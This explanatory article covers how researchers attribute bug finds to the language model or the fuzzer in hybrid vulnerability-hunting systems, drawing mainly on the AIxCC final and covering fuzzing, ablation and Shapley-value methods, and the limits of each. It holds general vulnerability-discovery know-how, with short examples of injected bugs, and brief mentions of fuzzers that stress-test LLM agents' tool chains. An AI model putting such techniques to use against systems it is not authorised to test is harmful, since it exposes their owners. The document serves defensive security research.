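# Ablation studies of AI bug-finding systems: what the language model finds and what the fuzzer finds

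## What are the parts of a hybrid bug-hunting system?

A hybrid bug-hunting system searches software for security flaws by combining a large language model with older testing tools. The most important of these is the fuzzer, a program that runs other programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The language model can read source code, flag places that may contain mistakes, and write code or test inputs. When the system reports a bug, it is often unclear which part found it. Researchers try to find out with an ablation study, in which they remove one component, run the rest again and count the bugs the system no longer finds.

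Much of the evidence comes from one contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Seven of the 42 competing teams reached the final in summer 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that final in detail, using the finalists' code and the organizers' database. Organizers and members of three competing teams, including the winner, helped write it, so it is an insiders' account.

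### How a fuzzer finds a bug

Fuzzing starts with a harness. A library such as an image decoder does not run by itself, so a programmer writes a small function that accepts an array of bytes and passes them to the library. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for the fuzzer that AIxCC used to check submissions, a harness must tolerate any input, including empty, huge or malformed input, and should be fast and as deterministic as possible. The fuzzer cannot test code that the harness never calls, however long the fuzzer runs.

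The fuzzer then needs seeds, the starting inputs that make up its first corpus. For a graphics library, these might be a few small PNG, JPG and GIF files. A fuzzer can start without seeds, but it works less efficiently if the library takes complex, structured input. The fuzzer repeatedly takes an input from the corpus, mutates it (flipping a bit, inserting or erasing bytes, splicing two inputs together) and runs the harness on the result.

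Coverage feedback makes fuzzing more efficient than blind guessing. The compiler adds instrumentation that records which parts of the code each input executes. If a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to the corpus and mutates it further. LLVM's toy example is a program that crashes only on the input "HI!" and checks the three characters one at a time. Random three-byte guesses would need about 16.8 million attempts on average (256 × 256 × 256). With feedback, an input that begins with "H" already reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it, and further mutations can produce an input that begins with "HI". In the sample run, the fuzzer had saved four inputs that reached new code within 1,700 attempts.

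This also explains where fuzzers get stuck, since they work well only when they can progress in small steps. A checksum over a block of data either matches or fails, so a nearly correct input gets the fuzzer no further than a wrong one. The LLVM project suggests compiling a special version of the program with such checks switched off. A milder remedy is a dictionary, a list of keywords and byte sequences that the fuzzer can insert whole instead of assembling them by chance.

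A fuzzer can execute a faulty line without detecting the bug, because many errors are silent. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually continues with a junk value. Sanitizers turn such errors into visible crashes. AddressSanitizer catches bad memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches integer overflows, among other errors. For Java, the fuzzer Jazzer has detectors for dangerous operations such as running a command taken from the input. libFuzzer also reports a failure if an input takes too long to run or uses too much memory. Together, these checks form the oracle, which determines what counts as a bug. One AIxCC vulnerability, a signed integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, needed UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, because a fuzzer running with AddressSanitizer alone could execute the faulty line repeatedly without reporting the error.

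The last step is deduplication. One mistake can yield thousands of crashing inputs, so the system has to group them. A common method compares stack traces, the lists of functions that were active when the program crashed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method, with extra rules for particular kinds of bug, in the system that won the AIxCC competition. In the AIxCC final, several teams' methods wrongly merged five separate buffer overflows that were in one function of shadowsocks, a networking tool, and differed only by line number. Any count of bugs found therefore depends partly on the grouping rule.

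### Static analysis, directed fuzzing and concolic execution

Static analysis examines source code without running it and lists places that match a known pattern of error as bug candidates. It covers the whole codebase quickly and needs no harness, but it doesn't produce inputs that trigger the bugs, and many of its reports are false alarms.

A directed fuzzer keeps the ordinary fuzzing loop but favors inputs whose execution comes closer to a chosen line of code. This helps when a static analyzer or a recent code change has already pointed to a suspicious place.

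Concolic execution (the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on a real input and records each branch condition as a formula over the input bytes. A solver then finds bytes that would send the program down the other branch. In one step, the solver can meet an arithmetic condition that random mutation would almost never meet, but the formulas become unmanageable in large programs. Of the seven AIxCC finalists, two used directed fuzzing and only one, Team Atlanta, used concolic execution.

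### The jobs a language model can take

A hybrid system can use a language model in almost any of its parts. The table lists the main jobs and, according to the code comparison by Zhang and colleagues, how many finalists used a model for each.

| Job | What the model produces | Finalists using a model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing harnesses | Code that connects a library's functions to a fuzzer | Not scored |
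| Writing seeds | Starting inputs, usually as Python scripts that generate them | 6 of 7 |
| Writing input generators and grammars | Programs or format rules that yield many valid inputs | 3 of 7 |
| Making dictionaries | Keywords and byte strings for the fuzzer to insert | 1 of 7 |
| Proposing bug candidates | Code locations that look vulnerable | 5 of 7 |
| Writing proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) | An input meant to trigger a particular bug | 5 of 7 |
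| Judging reports | A verdict on whether a reported flaw is real | 4 of 7 |

At the start of a run, the model reads the harness, infers the input format and writes a first corpus of seeds. Later, when the fuzzer stalls at a branch, the model writes an input meant to get past it. Systems tend to have the model write Python scripts that generate these inputs rather than the raw bytes, probably because a script can compute a length field or compress a block of data, which models do badly without running code.

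A seed and a PoV are both bytes that go into a harness, but they serve different purposes. A seed is written by the model to reach new code, where the fuzzer can then look for a crash, while a PoV is written to trigger the crash directly. In practice, a seed sometimes crashes the program immediately, and a failed PoV often makes an excellent seed.

Judging is the least visible of these jobs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how the team Theori ran a static analyzer that generated thousands of candidate bugs and had models reason about which were real. Trail of Bits, a security firm competing in the final, wrote it from interviews before the results were out. The organizers also tested judging separately by giving the systems 13 static-analysis reports to assess, eight valid and five invalid. The table counts the teams that used a model's verdict on those reports.

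### Two pipelines and the traffic between them

Trail of Bits sorted the finalists into teams that added models to traditional tools, teams that put the model first, and teams in between. Zhang and colleagues sorted techniques instead, which is more useful for attribution because most teams combined both approaches. They found two pipelines that end in a PoV.

The fuzzing pipeline runs many fuzzer processes in parallel and uses the language model to make them more effective. All seven finalists ran parallel fuzzers, and five started them on seeds collected before the competition from public sources such as GitHub. The model also writes seeds, grammars and dictionaries for the fuzzers. Two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, produced PoVs only through this pipeline.

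In the model pipeline, the model writes the triggering input itself. The system usually starts by filtering a list of bug candidates. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools in a loop, then takes a candidate, writes an input, runs it through the harness, studies the result and tries again. Besides the source code, agents could typically consult some mix of call paths, coverage data, runtime logs and a debugger. Four of the five teams with such agents also gave them advice specific to the type of weakness. Three teams used one agent to get execution to the suspicious line and another to turn that into a crash. The system still needs the harness and the sanitizer, both classical components, to check whether the model was right.

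The pipelines exchange inputs through the fuzzer's corpus directory. libFuzzer periodically rereads this directory to pick up files left by other fuzzer processes, and it handles files from a language model the same way. Five finalists passed the output of their PoV-writing agents to the fuzzers, including failed and half-finished attempts, in the hope that mutation would produce a working PoV. Three also had their fuzzers send the agents coverage data and inputs that had reached a suspicious line without crashing.

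Suppose a candidate bug lies deep inside a PDF parser. An LLM agent writes a valid PDF that reaches the right function, but one field has the wrong value, so the parser doesn't crash. The file goes into the corpus, a fuzzer alters a few bytes, and the sanitizer reports a crash. The crash is recorded as the fuzzer's find, although without the agent's file the fuzzer might never have produced a PDF that reached that function. When inputs pass from the fuzzer to the agent instead, the agent can be credited with a crash that the fuzzer had nearly reached.

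### The AIxCC final as a body of evidence

The scored round opened on June 26, 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits, and nobody could touch the systems once the round began. No team used up either budget. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on models. The split varied widely. 42-b3yond-6ug spent about $1,100 on models and $38,700 on computing, while Trail of Bits spent more on models than on computing. The teams used mid-2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3. Zhang and colleagues note a jump in bug-finding ability in early 2026, so the final's results probably understate what a current model would add.

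The tasks used real C and Java projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The projects ranged from libexif, a photo metadata reader with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million. In full mode, systems had 12 hours to find a bug that could be anywhere in the code. In delta mode, they had six hours and also received a code change, and only crashes that the change made possible counted. The changes with an injected vulnerability were fairly short, between 163 and 1,407 lines, so they gave any system that can read code a strong hint about where to look.

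The organizers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, inspired by old bugs, so that models could not recall them from training data. In *AIxCC curl details*, the lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, reviewed the ones in that project. One was a new parser for a web header that copied the header's value into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Others were in handlers for made-up protocols. The developer found them rather straightforward and not deeply hidden, but said they had hardly looked at the other projects. A fuzzer-only rerun after the contest triggered 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, which also suggests that many were not very hard to find. The final is a better test of how systems perform across many real codebases than of how they handle very difficult bugs.

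Sources give two totals for the injected vulnerabilities, 70 and 63. At the award ceremony in August 2025, Carney reported that the teams had together found 54 out of 70, or 77%. The winning team's technical report and a DARPA podcast also give 70. The organizers later reviewed the count and reduced it to 63, which raised the share found to 86%, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The note does not explain what happened to the other seven. Zhang and colleagues also use 63, made up of 40 in C and 23 in Java, or 33 in full mode and 30 in delta mode. The corrected total is the one to use, and percentages from before the correction, such as the 61% that Kim and colleagues give for Team Atlanta's own finds, need care. The number of genuine, previously unknown bugs also changed, from 18 in DARPA's announcement to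 25 in the later study.

The number of tasks also differs between accounts. Zhang and colleagues count 53, of which 48 were scored. The scored tasks came from 24 projects, with 16 tasks in full mode and 32 in delta mode. Eight of the 48 had no injected vulnerability and could yield only unknown bugs. The five unscored tasks had no harnesses. They add four projects, which gives the 28 repositories on the organizers' slides.

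DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that lets an input crash the program through a supplied harness. A flaw that no harness reaches, or that never leads to a crash, could not score. Every scored task came with at least one harness, and the 24 projects had 301 between them. The organizers and the OSS-Fuzz community had already decided which functions to expose to a fuzzer and written the code to do it. Models can also do this work, and DARPA's archive of the competition includes SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses for code an attacker can reach. But the final's scores cannot measure what model-written harnesses add.

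## How can one tell which component found a bug?

This question can mean which component produced the input that crashed the program, or which component the system needed to find the bug. In the PDF example above, the fuzzer produced the crashing input but needed the language model's file to do so. Logs show which component produced an input, but researchers have to run the system without a component to learn whether it was needed.

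### Credit from the logs

Final-step attribution credits each bug to the component that produced the input that triggered it. Of the available methods, it needs the fewest resources, since an analyst can do it with one run and a decent log. Kim and colleagues use this kind of attribution in the tables that break down Team Atlanta's results.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports both such credits and removal experiments, so one can compare the two methods on the same bugs. The system is the successor to the one that finished fourth in AIxCC. Its developers tested it on the final's 40 C vulnerabilities and told it which harness and sanitizer to use for each. It has two fuzzers. The Global Fuzzer runs in the background on seeds written by a model. The SP Fuzzer, named for "suspicious point" (a bug candidate), runs the PoVs that an LLM agent writes for one candidate and mutates those that fail. The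 system found 36 of the 40 bugs. According to the paper's bug-by-bug table, the Global Fuzzer found 21 of them and the SP Fuzzer found 15.

Each credit goes to the component that triggered the bug first. The Global Fuzzer triggered one Wireshark overflow after one second and several others in under half a minute, before an agent could have got far. The log does not show whether the agent would have found the same bugs later. The two labels also do not separate the fuzzing's contribution from the model's, because both fuzzers work on files the model wrote.

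A more informative method is to trace a triggering input back through its ancestor seeds. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for six known vulnerabilities in *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing*. They used the fuzzer AFLGo, which records each saved input's parent seed in its file name. Most triggering inputs were at most seven generations away from the initial seed, few enough to inspect by hand. The study used these lineages to judge how well directed fuzzing works, but an analyst could also use them to tell which component found a bug. If the chain starts with a model-written file, the analyst can credit the model with the seed and the fuzzer with the mutations.

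Lineage does not always settle which component found a bug. Fuzzers sometimes splice two inputs together, so a file can have one parent from the model and another from a human-made corpus. Some help leaves no ancestor file, such as a coverage report that shows an agent where to look. Most importantly, descent from a seed does not prove that the seed was necessary, because the fuzzer might have reached the same bug from another one. A model can also both reject a bug and help to find it. In the FuzzingBrain V2 test, the model that checks bug candidates dismissed a real Wireshark bug as a false alarm, but the system also writes seeds based on dismissed candidates, and it found the bug through those.

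### Removing a component, or running it alone

A leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time, which directly tests whether each is needed to find a bug. In a standalone run, researchers use only one component, along with the harness and sanitizer, and count the bugs it finds.

In the FuzzingBrain V2 experiments, the system still found 35 bugs without the Global Fuzzer, so that component was almost dispensable even though it had been credited with 21 bugs. The net loss was one bug, from a group of nine hard ones that had all been credited to the SP Fuzzer in the full run. Without the SP Fuzzer, the system found only 19 bugs. This larger loss needs careful interpretation because the SP Fuzzer also executes the agent's PoVs, so removing it takes away most of the agent's contribution along with the mutation.

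A small share of the credited finds is also an unreliable guide to a component's importance. When Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved Team Atlanta's system to a new platform in *OSS-CRS*, they left out its concolic execution module because it caused compatibility problems. They expected little harm because the module had contributed only 1.7% of the system's results in the competition. They may well be right, but a module that rarely produces the final input could still supply seeds on which other finds depend. Settling this requires running the system without the module.

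In a pipeline, where each stage works on the output of the stage before, leave-one-out losses can count the same bug more than once. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a system that looks for vulnerabilities in LLM agents that use several tools in sequence, found 365 in total. It found 302 fewer without the step that extracts chains of tools, 269 fewer without the step that makes prompts lead reliably along a chain, and 233 fewer without mutation. The losses add up to 804, more than twice the total, because a bug that needs all three steps counts three times. Losing 302 of 365 therefore doesn't mean that chain extraction deserves 83% of the credit.

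### Synergy and redundancy: a worked example

Let *v*(*S*) be the number of distinct bugs a system finds when only the components in the set *S* are running. If *N* is the set of all components, then component *i* has a standalone score of *v*({*i*}) and a leave-one-out score of *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over all the situations in between. Imagine switching on the components one at a time, in every possible order, and noting each time how many bugs the newcomer adds. The average of a component's additions is its Shapley value. With *n* components, the formula is

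φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. If a system with no components finds nothing, the values always add up to the total number of bugs, so they divide the credit without counting anything twice. With two components there are only two orders, and the Shapley value is simply the average of the standalone and leave-one-out scores.

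Suppose a fuzzer F and a language model L together find seven bugs. In case A, each finds few bugs alone. In case B, each finds nearly as many alone as the two find together.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| F alone | 3 | 6 |
| L alone | 2 | 5 |
| F and L together | 7 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out score of F | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Leave-one-out score of L | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Shapley value of F | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 |
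| Shapley value of L | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 |
| Together minus the two standalone scores | +2 | −4 |

Case A shows synergy. The two components find at most five bugs separately, so at least two of the seven require both. Case B shows redundancy. One component finds six bugs alone and the other finds five. Assuming that the combined system finds everything that either component finds alone, at least four of the seven bugs can be found by either component alone. Without the model, the system would find four fewer bugs in case A but only one fewer in case B, where a team short of money might reasonably drop it. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so they don't distinguish the two.

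Leave-one-out scores do differ between the cases, but they mislead in another way if read as shares of the credit. They add up to nine in case A and only three in case B, which leaves four of case B's bugs credited to no component. Standalone scores err in the opposite direction, adding up to five in case A and eleven in case B.

The interaction, in the last row of the table, separates the two cases, but it is a net figure, equal to the number of bugs that need both components minus the number that either could find alone. A system with three bugs of each kind would have an interaction of zero, as if its components worked independently. The best record is therefore a list of which configurations found each bug. Readers can calculate all the other figures from that list, but they can't reconstruct it from one number per component.

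The counts in *FuzzingBrain V2* are complete enough to apply this to a real system. If one treats everything except the two fuzzers as fixed, and assumes that the system would find nothing with neither of them, the methods give these results:

| Method | Global Fuzzer | SP Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Final-step attribution | 21 | 15 |
| Without the other fuzzer | 19 | 35 |
| Leave-one-out score | 1 | 17 |
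| Shapley value | 10 | 26 |

The interaction is 36 − 19 − 35 = −18, so this is a case of redundancy. Final-step credits and Shapley values both add up to 36 but rank different fuzzers first.

Some bugs are found only when the language model and the fuzzer work together. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GONDAR, a system in which LLM agents and the Java fuzzer Jazzer exchange inputs, on 54 vulnerabilities. The combination found seven that neither the agents nor the fuzzer could find alone. One agent writes inputs that reach a dangerous function call, and another turns such inputs into exploits. The fuzzer gives the second agent inputs that reach the call and mutates that agent's almost-working exploits, so each side can complete the other's work at several points.

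Researchers can also test whether an interaction is larger than chance would produce. Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, tested this for pairs of mutators, the small operations, such as flipping a bit, that a fuzzer applies to an input. They fitted a model with one term for each mutator and one for the pair, using 20 runs on each of 13 programs, and found that the pair term explained a significant part of the results. Adding it raised the share of variation explained from 63% to 85% for a JSON library, but only from 35% to 38% for the database SQLite. The same design would work for whole components, with repeated runs using neither component, each one alone, and both. How much two components help each other probably also depends on the program, so an average across programs could mislead.

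### Why Shapley values are rare in bug finding

The Shapley value is an established tool for comparing solvers, programs that tackle logic or optimization problems. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used it to measure what each SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true, adds to a collection of others. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) found that a constraint solver called Yuck made an important contribution to a portfolio despite ranking low in the 2021 competition. The methods can also disagree strongly about solvers. In *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016), the algorithm with the lowest standalone score and Shapley value had the highest leave-one-out score, presumably because it did well on just those problems where all the others did badly.

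Solvers are much easier to analyze in this way than bug-hunting systems. They normally run separately, so a researcher can run each solver once and work out the result of any combination by taking the best answer to each problem. Fuzzers and agents exchange inputs while they run, so every combination needs its own experiment. Five components have 31 combinations, and ten runs of each make 310 campaigns. One pass of FuzzingBrain V2 over the 40 bugs cost $1,786. At that price, all 310 campaigns would cost more than $550,000, although combinations without a model would be cheaper.

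Sampling can reduce the number of combinations to test. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) used it to estimate the contributions of researchers in a large university assessment to within 5%, with 99% probability. A computer can calculate the value of each combination in that problem, but in bug finding each sampled combination would still take hours of fuzzing and give a noisy result. *SHAPFUZZ* (2023) does use the Shapley value in fuzzing, but applies it to the bytes of an input to decide which ones to mutate.

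### Comparing whole systems

Without an ablation, one can only compare systems of different design. If every system with a component finds a bug and every system without it misses the bug, the component probably mattered. Zhang and colleagues rely on such comparisons for AIxCC and name the lack of an ablation study as a limitation. They note, for example, that the two finalists with directed fuzzing found no delta-mode bug that all the other finalists missed. They take this as a sign that the finalists succeeded in delta mode because of the models' reasoning rather than directed fuzzing.

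The systems differ in many ways at once, which weakens this method. In AIxCC the biggest difference was often reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through the round, probably because of a Wireshark task whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task from one Java project. A missed bug may therefore mean only that a server had crashed. Seven systems are also far too few to separate the effects of dozens of techniques. Chin and colleagues write that the competition offered no way to attribute results to individual techniques. Their platform, OSS-CRS, is meant to allow controlled comparisons by running components from different teams on the same programs with fixed limits on processors, memory and model spending.

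### What happens to the removed component's budget

Removing a component frees processor time and model credits. An ablation that leaves these unused measures what the component added to the system, while one that gives them to the remaining components measures whether the component was a better use of the money than running more of the others. The second version is a stricter test of the removed component, and it is the relevant one for a team deciding what to buy.

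This matters more for teams that spent a larger share of their money on models. 42-b3yond-6ug spent very little on them, so moving that money to the fuzzers would have increased its computing budget by only about 3%. The same change would have more than doubled Trail of Bits' computing budget.

A fuzzer given more processor time does not necessarily find more bugs. Fleischer and colleagues gave Jazzer three processor cores for 12 hours per harness, and it exploited eight of the 54 Java vulnerabilities. They then gave it 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much processor time. It reached three more of the vulnerable calls but still exploited only eight vulnerabilities. The large run cost $3,264, slightly more than the $3,051 for GONDAR, which exploited up to 41. On this benchmark, the model's advantage does not come from a larger budget. The result may not carry over to C programs, where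 fuzzers face fewer obstacles that more computing cannot overcome.

The time limit can also affect an ablation's result. Without its Global Fuzzer, FuzzingBrain V2 lost only one bug, but its average time per find rose from 12 to 24 minutes in delta mode and from 18 to 31 in full mode. The limits were two and four hours, respectively. With a 20-minute limit, the same ablation would probably have shown a much larger loss. Preparation time can also distort a comparison. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found four that let the new tool prepare before the clock started. A hybrid system gets the same advantage if its model reads the code and writes seeds before the timed run begins.

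### Chance

Fuzzers mutate inputs at random, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a system finds a certain bug in half of its runs, with or without the component under study. With one full run and one ablated run, there is a one-in-four chance that only the full run finds the bug, which makes the component appear necessary. There is an equal chance that only the ablated run finds it. Researchers who list only the bugs that the ablated run missed will therefore exaggerate the component's importance.

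A system sometimes finds a bug with a component removed that it misses with the component present. FuzzingBrain V2 found one bug in shadowsocks only when its developers removed the model that checks bug candidates. They suspect that another bug normally kept the system from reaching it. That is plausible, but the paper gives only one count per configuration, so the difference could also be luck. If they are right, the worked example's assumption that adding a component never loses a bug does not always hold.

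The usual remedy is to repeat the runs and apply a statistical test. Klees and colleagues (2018) urged this in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* after finding that 17 of 32 fuzzing papers did not mention the number of runs. Practice has been slow to change. In the review by Schloegel and colleagues, 55% of the papers used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, and 63% used no statistical test.

Three runs per configuration, a common choice, are too few for the usual test, the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the results. Three results from each of two systems can fall into 20 different orders, and in two of these every run of one system beats every run of the other. Equally good systems would therefore produce such a result by chance 10% of the time, which is above the customary 5% threshold. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs and a measure of effect size,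 such as the probability that a random run of one system beats a random run of the other. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) recommends 30 runs, because fuzzers that use machine learning can vary more between runs than ordinary ones.

The number of bugs a system finds varies less between runs than the specific bugs it finds. *ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer for the tools that LLM agents call, in which a model chooses the security checks and writes the seeds before fuzzing starts. Three runs reported 436, 428 and 427 bugs, though not always the same ones. Without the model the count fell to 293, a drop far larger than the variation between runs. One can therefore trust that the model increased the total, but a single run can't establish that a particular bug needed the model. The repeated runs also reused the model's saved answers, so they measure only the variation caused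 by the fuzzer's randomness.

How researchers combine repeated runs also affects the results. A bug found in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of being found at least once in three runs. The parallel-fuzzing baseline for AIxCC counts every bug found in any of three runs, whereas each finalist competed only once.

### Counting inputs or bugs

If researchers count crashing inputs (PoVs), a component that produces many of them for one bug looks productive. In the AIxCC final, Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability. Counting only the crashes that a fuzzer labels as unique partly solves this problem. When Schloegel and colleagues reexamined the fuzzer MemLock on three programs, it had far more "unique" crashes than the older fuzzer AFL but had found only three bugs, compared with AFL's four. In ToFu's main evaluation, reviewers removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates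 from 508 reported bugs, leaving 253. If one component produces more duplicates than another, removing them can reverse the two components' ranking.

A reliable check for known bugs, used by Wen and colleagues, is to run each crashing input on a version of the program in which the developers have fixed the bug. If the input no longer causes a failure, it triggered that bug. New bugs have no fix yet, so their number depends on human judgment or a grouping rule. When several components trigger the same bug, crediting only the fastest favors fuzzers on easy bugs, as in the FuzzingBrain V2 results, while crediting every component that succeeds shows the overlap.

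### Shared corpora and help from earlier models

When components share a corpus, records of what each one found cannot fully separate their contributions. *EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example with two fuzzers and four targets in a program. Working separately, the fuzzers reach two of the targets between them. If they exchange seeds, they reach all four, because one fuzzer gets past a check on a text string and the other continues from that input. A log would list the last two targets under the fuzzer that reached them, although neither fuzzer could have done so alone.

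The storage format can make it harder to tell which component found a bug. OSS-CRS names each shared file after a hash of its contents, so that identical files appear only once. Unlike AFLGo's file names, a hash doesn't identify the component that made the file or the seed it came from. Anyone who wants to trace lineages has to record that information separately.

The shared corpus can also preserve the effects of a component that an ablation is meant to remove. If researchers switch off the model but start the fuzzer on a corpus saved from an earlier full run, the fuzzer still uses the model's seeds. Each configuration has to start from the same files, and readers need to know which files those were. Half of the papers in the review by Schloegel and colleagues did not disclose their seeds.

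Models that helped before the run are harder to remove. Five AIxCC finalists collected seeds in advance, and three of them used a model to do so, for instance to infer which input format a harness expects. The fuzzers then read the resulting files during the competition. Models also wrote over 90% of the code of the first FuzzingBrain. Even CodeQL, a classical static analyzer, includes some AI-generated entries in its list of dangerous functions. Switching off access to the model at run time removes none of this. Such an ablation measures only what the model contributes during the run, so it could show no effect even if a model had largely built the system.

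## How many of the competition's bugs could a fuzzer find alone?

An ordinary fuzzer, running without a language model, found 34 of the 63 injected vulnerabilities (54%) in the AIxCC final. Zhang and colleagues ran this parallel-fuzzing baseline on the competition's tasks after the event. The finalists found 22 bugs that it missed, and neither the fuzzer nor any finalist found the remaining seven. Because the baseline ran separately from the finalists' systems, one can only infer the models' contribution from the difference in results.

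### The fuzzer-only experiment

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how hard each bug was to find, because they could rarely tell from the competition's logs why a system had found or missed one. The teams had uploaded only some of their logs, and not always in order. The researchers therefore ran an off-the-shelf parallel fuzzer from OSS-CRS only on the harnesses that could trigger an injected bug. Each harness got 16 processor cores, and the fuzzer processes on those cores shared their seeds. A run ended after six hours, or earlier if the fuzzer had found every expected bug. The researchers did three runs and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it. The experiment took 8,906 CPU-hours.

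Some of these conditions were much easier than the competition's. Nobody told the finalists which harness led to a bug, so they had to divide their computing among all the harnesses. Wireshark has 47, and giving each one 16 cores for six hours would take 4,512 CPU-hours, about half of what the whole experiment used. The fuzzer in the experiment also didn't have to recognize duplicates or keep running for six days.

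Other conditions favored the finalists. They had 12 hours for a full-mode task, twice the fuzzer's limit, and five brought seeds collected in advance. Their total also combines the results of seven systems, which together spent about $277,000 on computing. Zhang and colleagues describe the baseline as an approximation of what this configuration would have found in the competition, not as a general claim about fuzzing.

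| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by finalists | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All injected bugs | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The finalists found 54 bugs in total. Under good conditions, plain fuzzing could find all but the 22, which is 32 bugs, or about three-fifths of the total.

### Easy C projects and hard Java inputs

The fuzzer found 75% of the C bugs but only 17% of the Java bugs. The C figure is high partly by the organizers' design. According to their documents, the tasks from Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd were meant to test patching and deduplication more than bug finding. These three projects contain 21 of the 40 C bugs. If the fuzzer found all 21, it found only nine of the 19 in the other C projects. *FuzzingBrain V2* triggered several Wireshark bugs quickly, which confirms that some of these tasks were easy.

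Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the poor result in Java. First, the Java programs expect richly structured inputs, such as XML, and random mutation tends to break that structure.

The second is the type of bug. About half of the 23 Java bugs make the program hang, loop for too long or run out of memory, whereas nearly all the C bugs corrupt or misread memory. Coverage feedback probably doesn't help a fuzzer much with a slow loop, because an input that makes the loop run longer may not reach new code. Slow inputs also reduce how many inputs the fuzzer can try in six hours.

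The third reason is that the default seeds in OSS-Fuzz are worse for Java than for C. A patient person could fix this by collecting better files, so it isn't a limit of fuzzing itself. Jazzer's results in the test by Fleischer and colleagues suggest that more computing without better seeds would probably have achieved little.

### The 22 bugs that only the finalists found

Fifteen of the 22 were in delta mode. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the finalists were good at targeted detection, which means reading a change, working out what is wrong with it and writing an input that targets the flaw. One of their examples is the unchecked copy of a header's value in curl, described earlier. The missing check is obvious from reading the change, but the fuzzer did not trigger the bug in any of the three runs.

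They note that curl reaches this code through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to call, which makes the path hard to follow in the source. That hinders a static analyzer or a model, but it doesn't explain why the fuzzer failed, since a fuzzer runs the program and doesn't need to know the path in advance. The fuzzer more likely failed because an input has to spell the header's name correctly before the faulty code runs.

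The finalists could also produce inputs in complicated formats. One bug in pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, is in its handling of XFA forms, which are XML documents embedded in a PDF. The XML parser follows references to outside resources, so an attacker can make the program open files or contact servers. To trigger the bug, an input must be a valid PDF containing a valid form with such a reference. Mutation usually damages one of these layers before it gets the others right, but a model that has learned the formats can write a script that builds the whole file.

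A third group of bugs lies behind logical constraints, where a fuzzer gets no feedback that an input is nearly right. For example, commons-compress, a Java library for archives, has to reject file names that would place a file outside the target folder. The injected bug makes it check a name before converting the Unicode characters to a standard form, so a name can pass the check and then become dangerous. Almost every name a fuzzer tries runs the same code, but a model can work backwards from the conversion to a name that triggers the bug. Other bugs in this group involve compressed data, regular expressions and arithmetic conditions.

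These three abilities are an interpretation of what it takes to find each bug, not a record of how any system found it. They overlap, and one curl bug is an example of both the first and the second.

The share of delta-mode bugs is also high because the fuzzer left fewer full-mode bugs for the finalists to add. Of the 21 bugs in the three deliberately easy projects, 15 were in full mode. A fairer comparison counts only the bugs the fuzzer missed. According to the bug lists that Zhang and colleagues provide, the finalists found 15 of the 17 or 18 such bugs in delta mode and seven of the 11 or 12 in full mode. The code change seems to have helped, but these numbers are small, and a single troublesome pdfbox harness accounts for some of the full-mode misses.

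Some of the 22 are also rather artificial. Zhang and colleagues describe one of the curl bugs and one of the commons-compress bugs as backdoors in the style of hacking contests, labeled with the word "flag" and easily fixed by deletion. Such code stands out to anyone who reads it, but a fuzzer has to hit on its trigger conditions by chance. Ordinary programming mistakes aren't labeled, so reading the code is probably less of an advantage in finding them.

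### The bugs that nobody found

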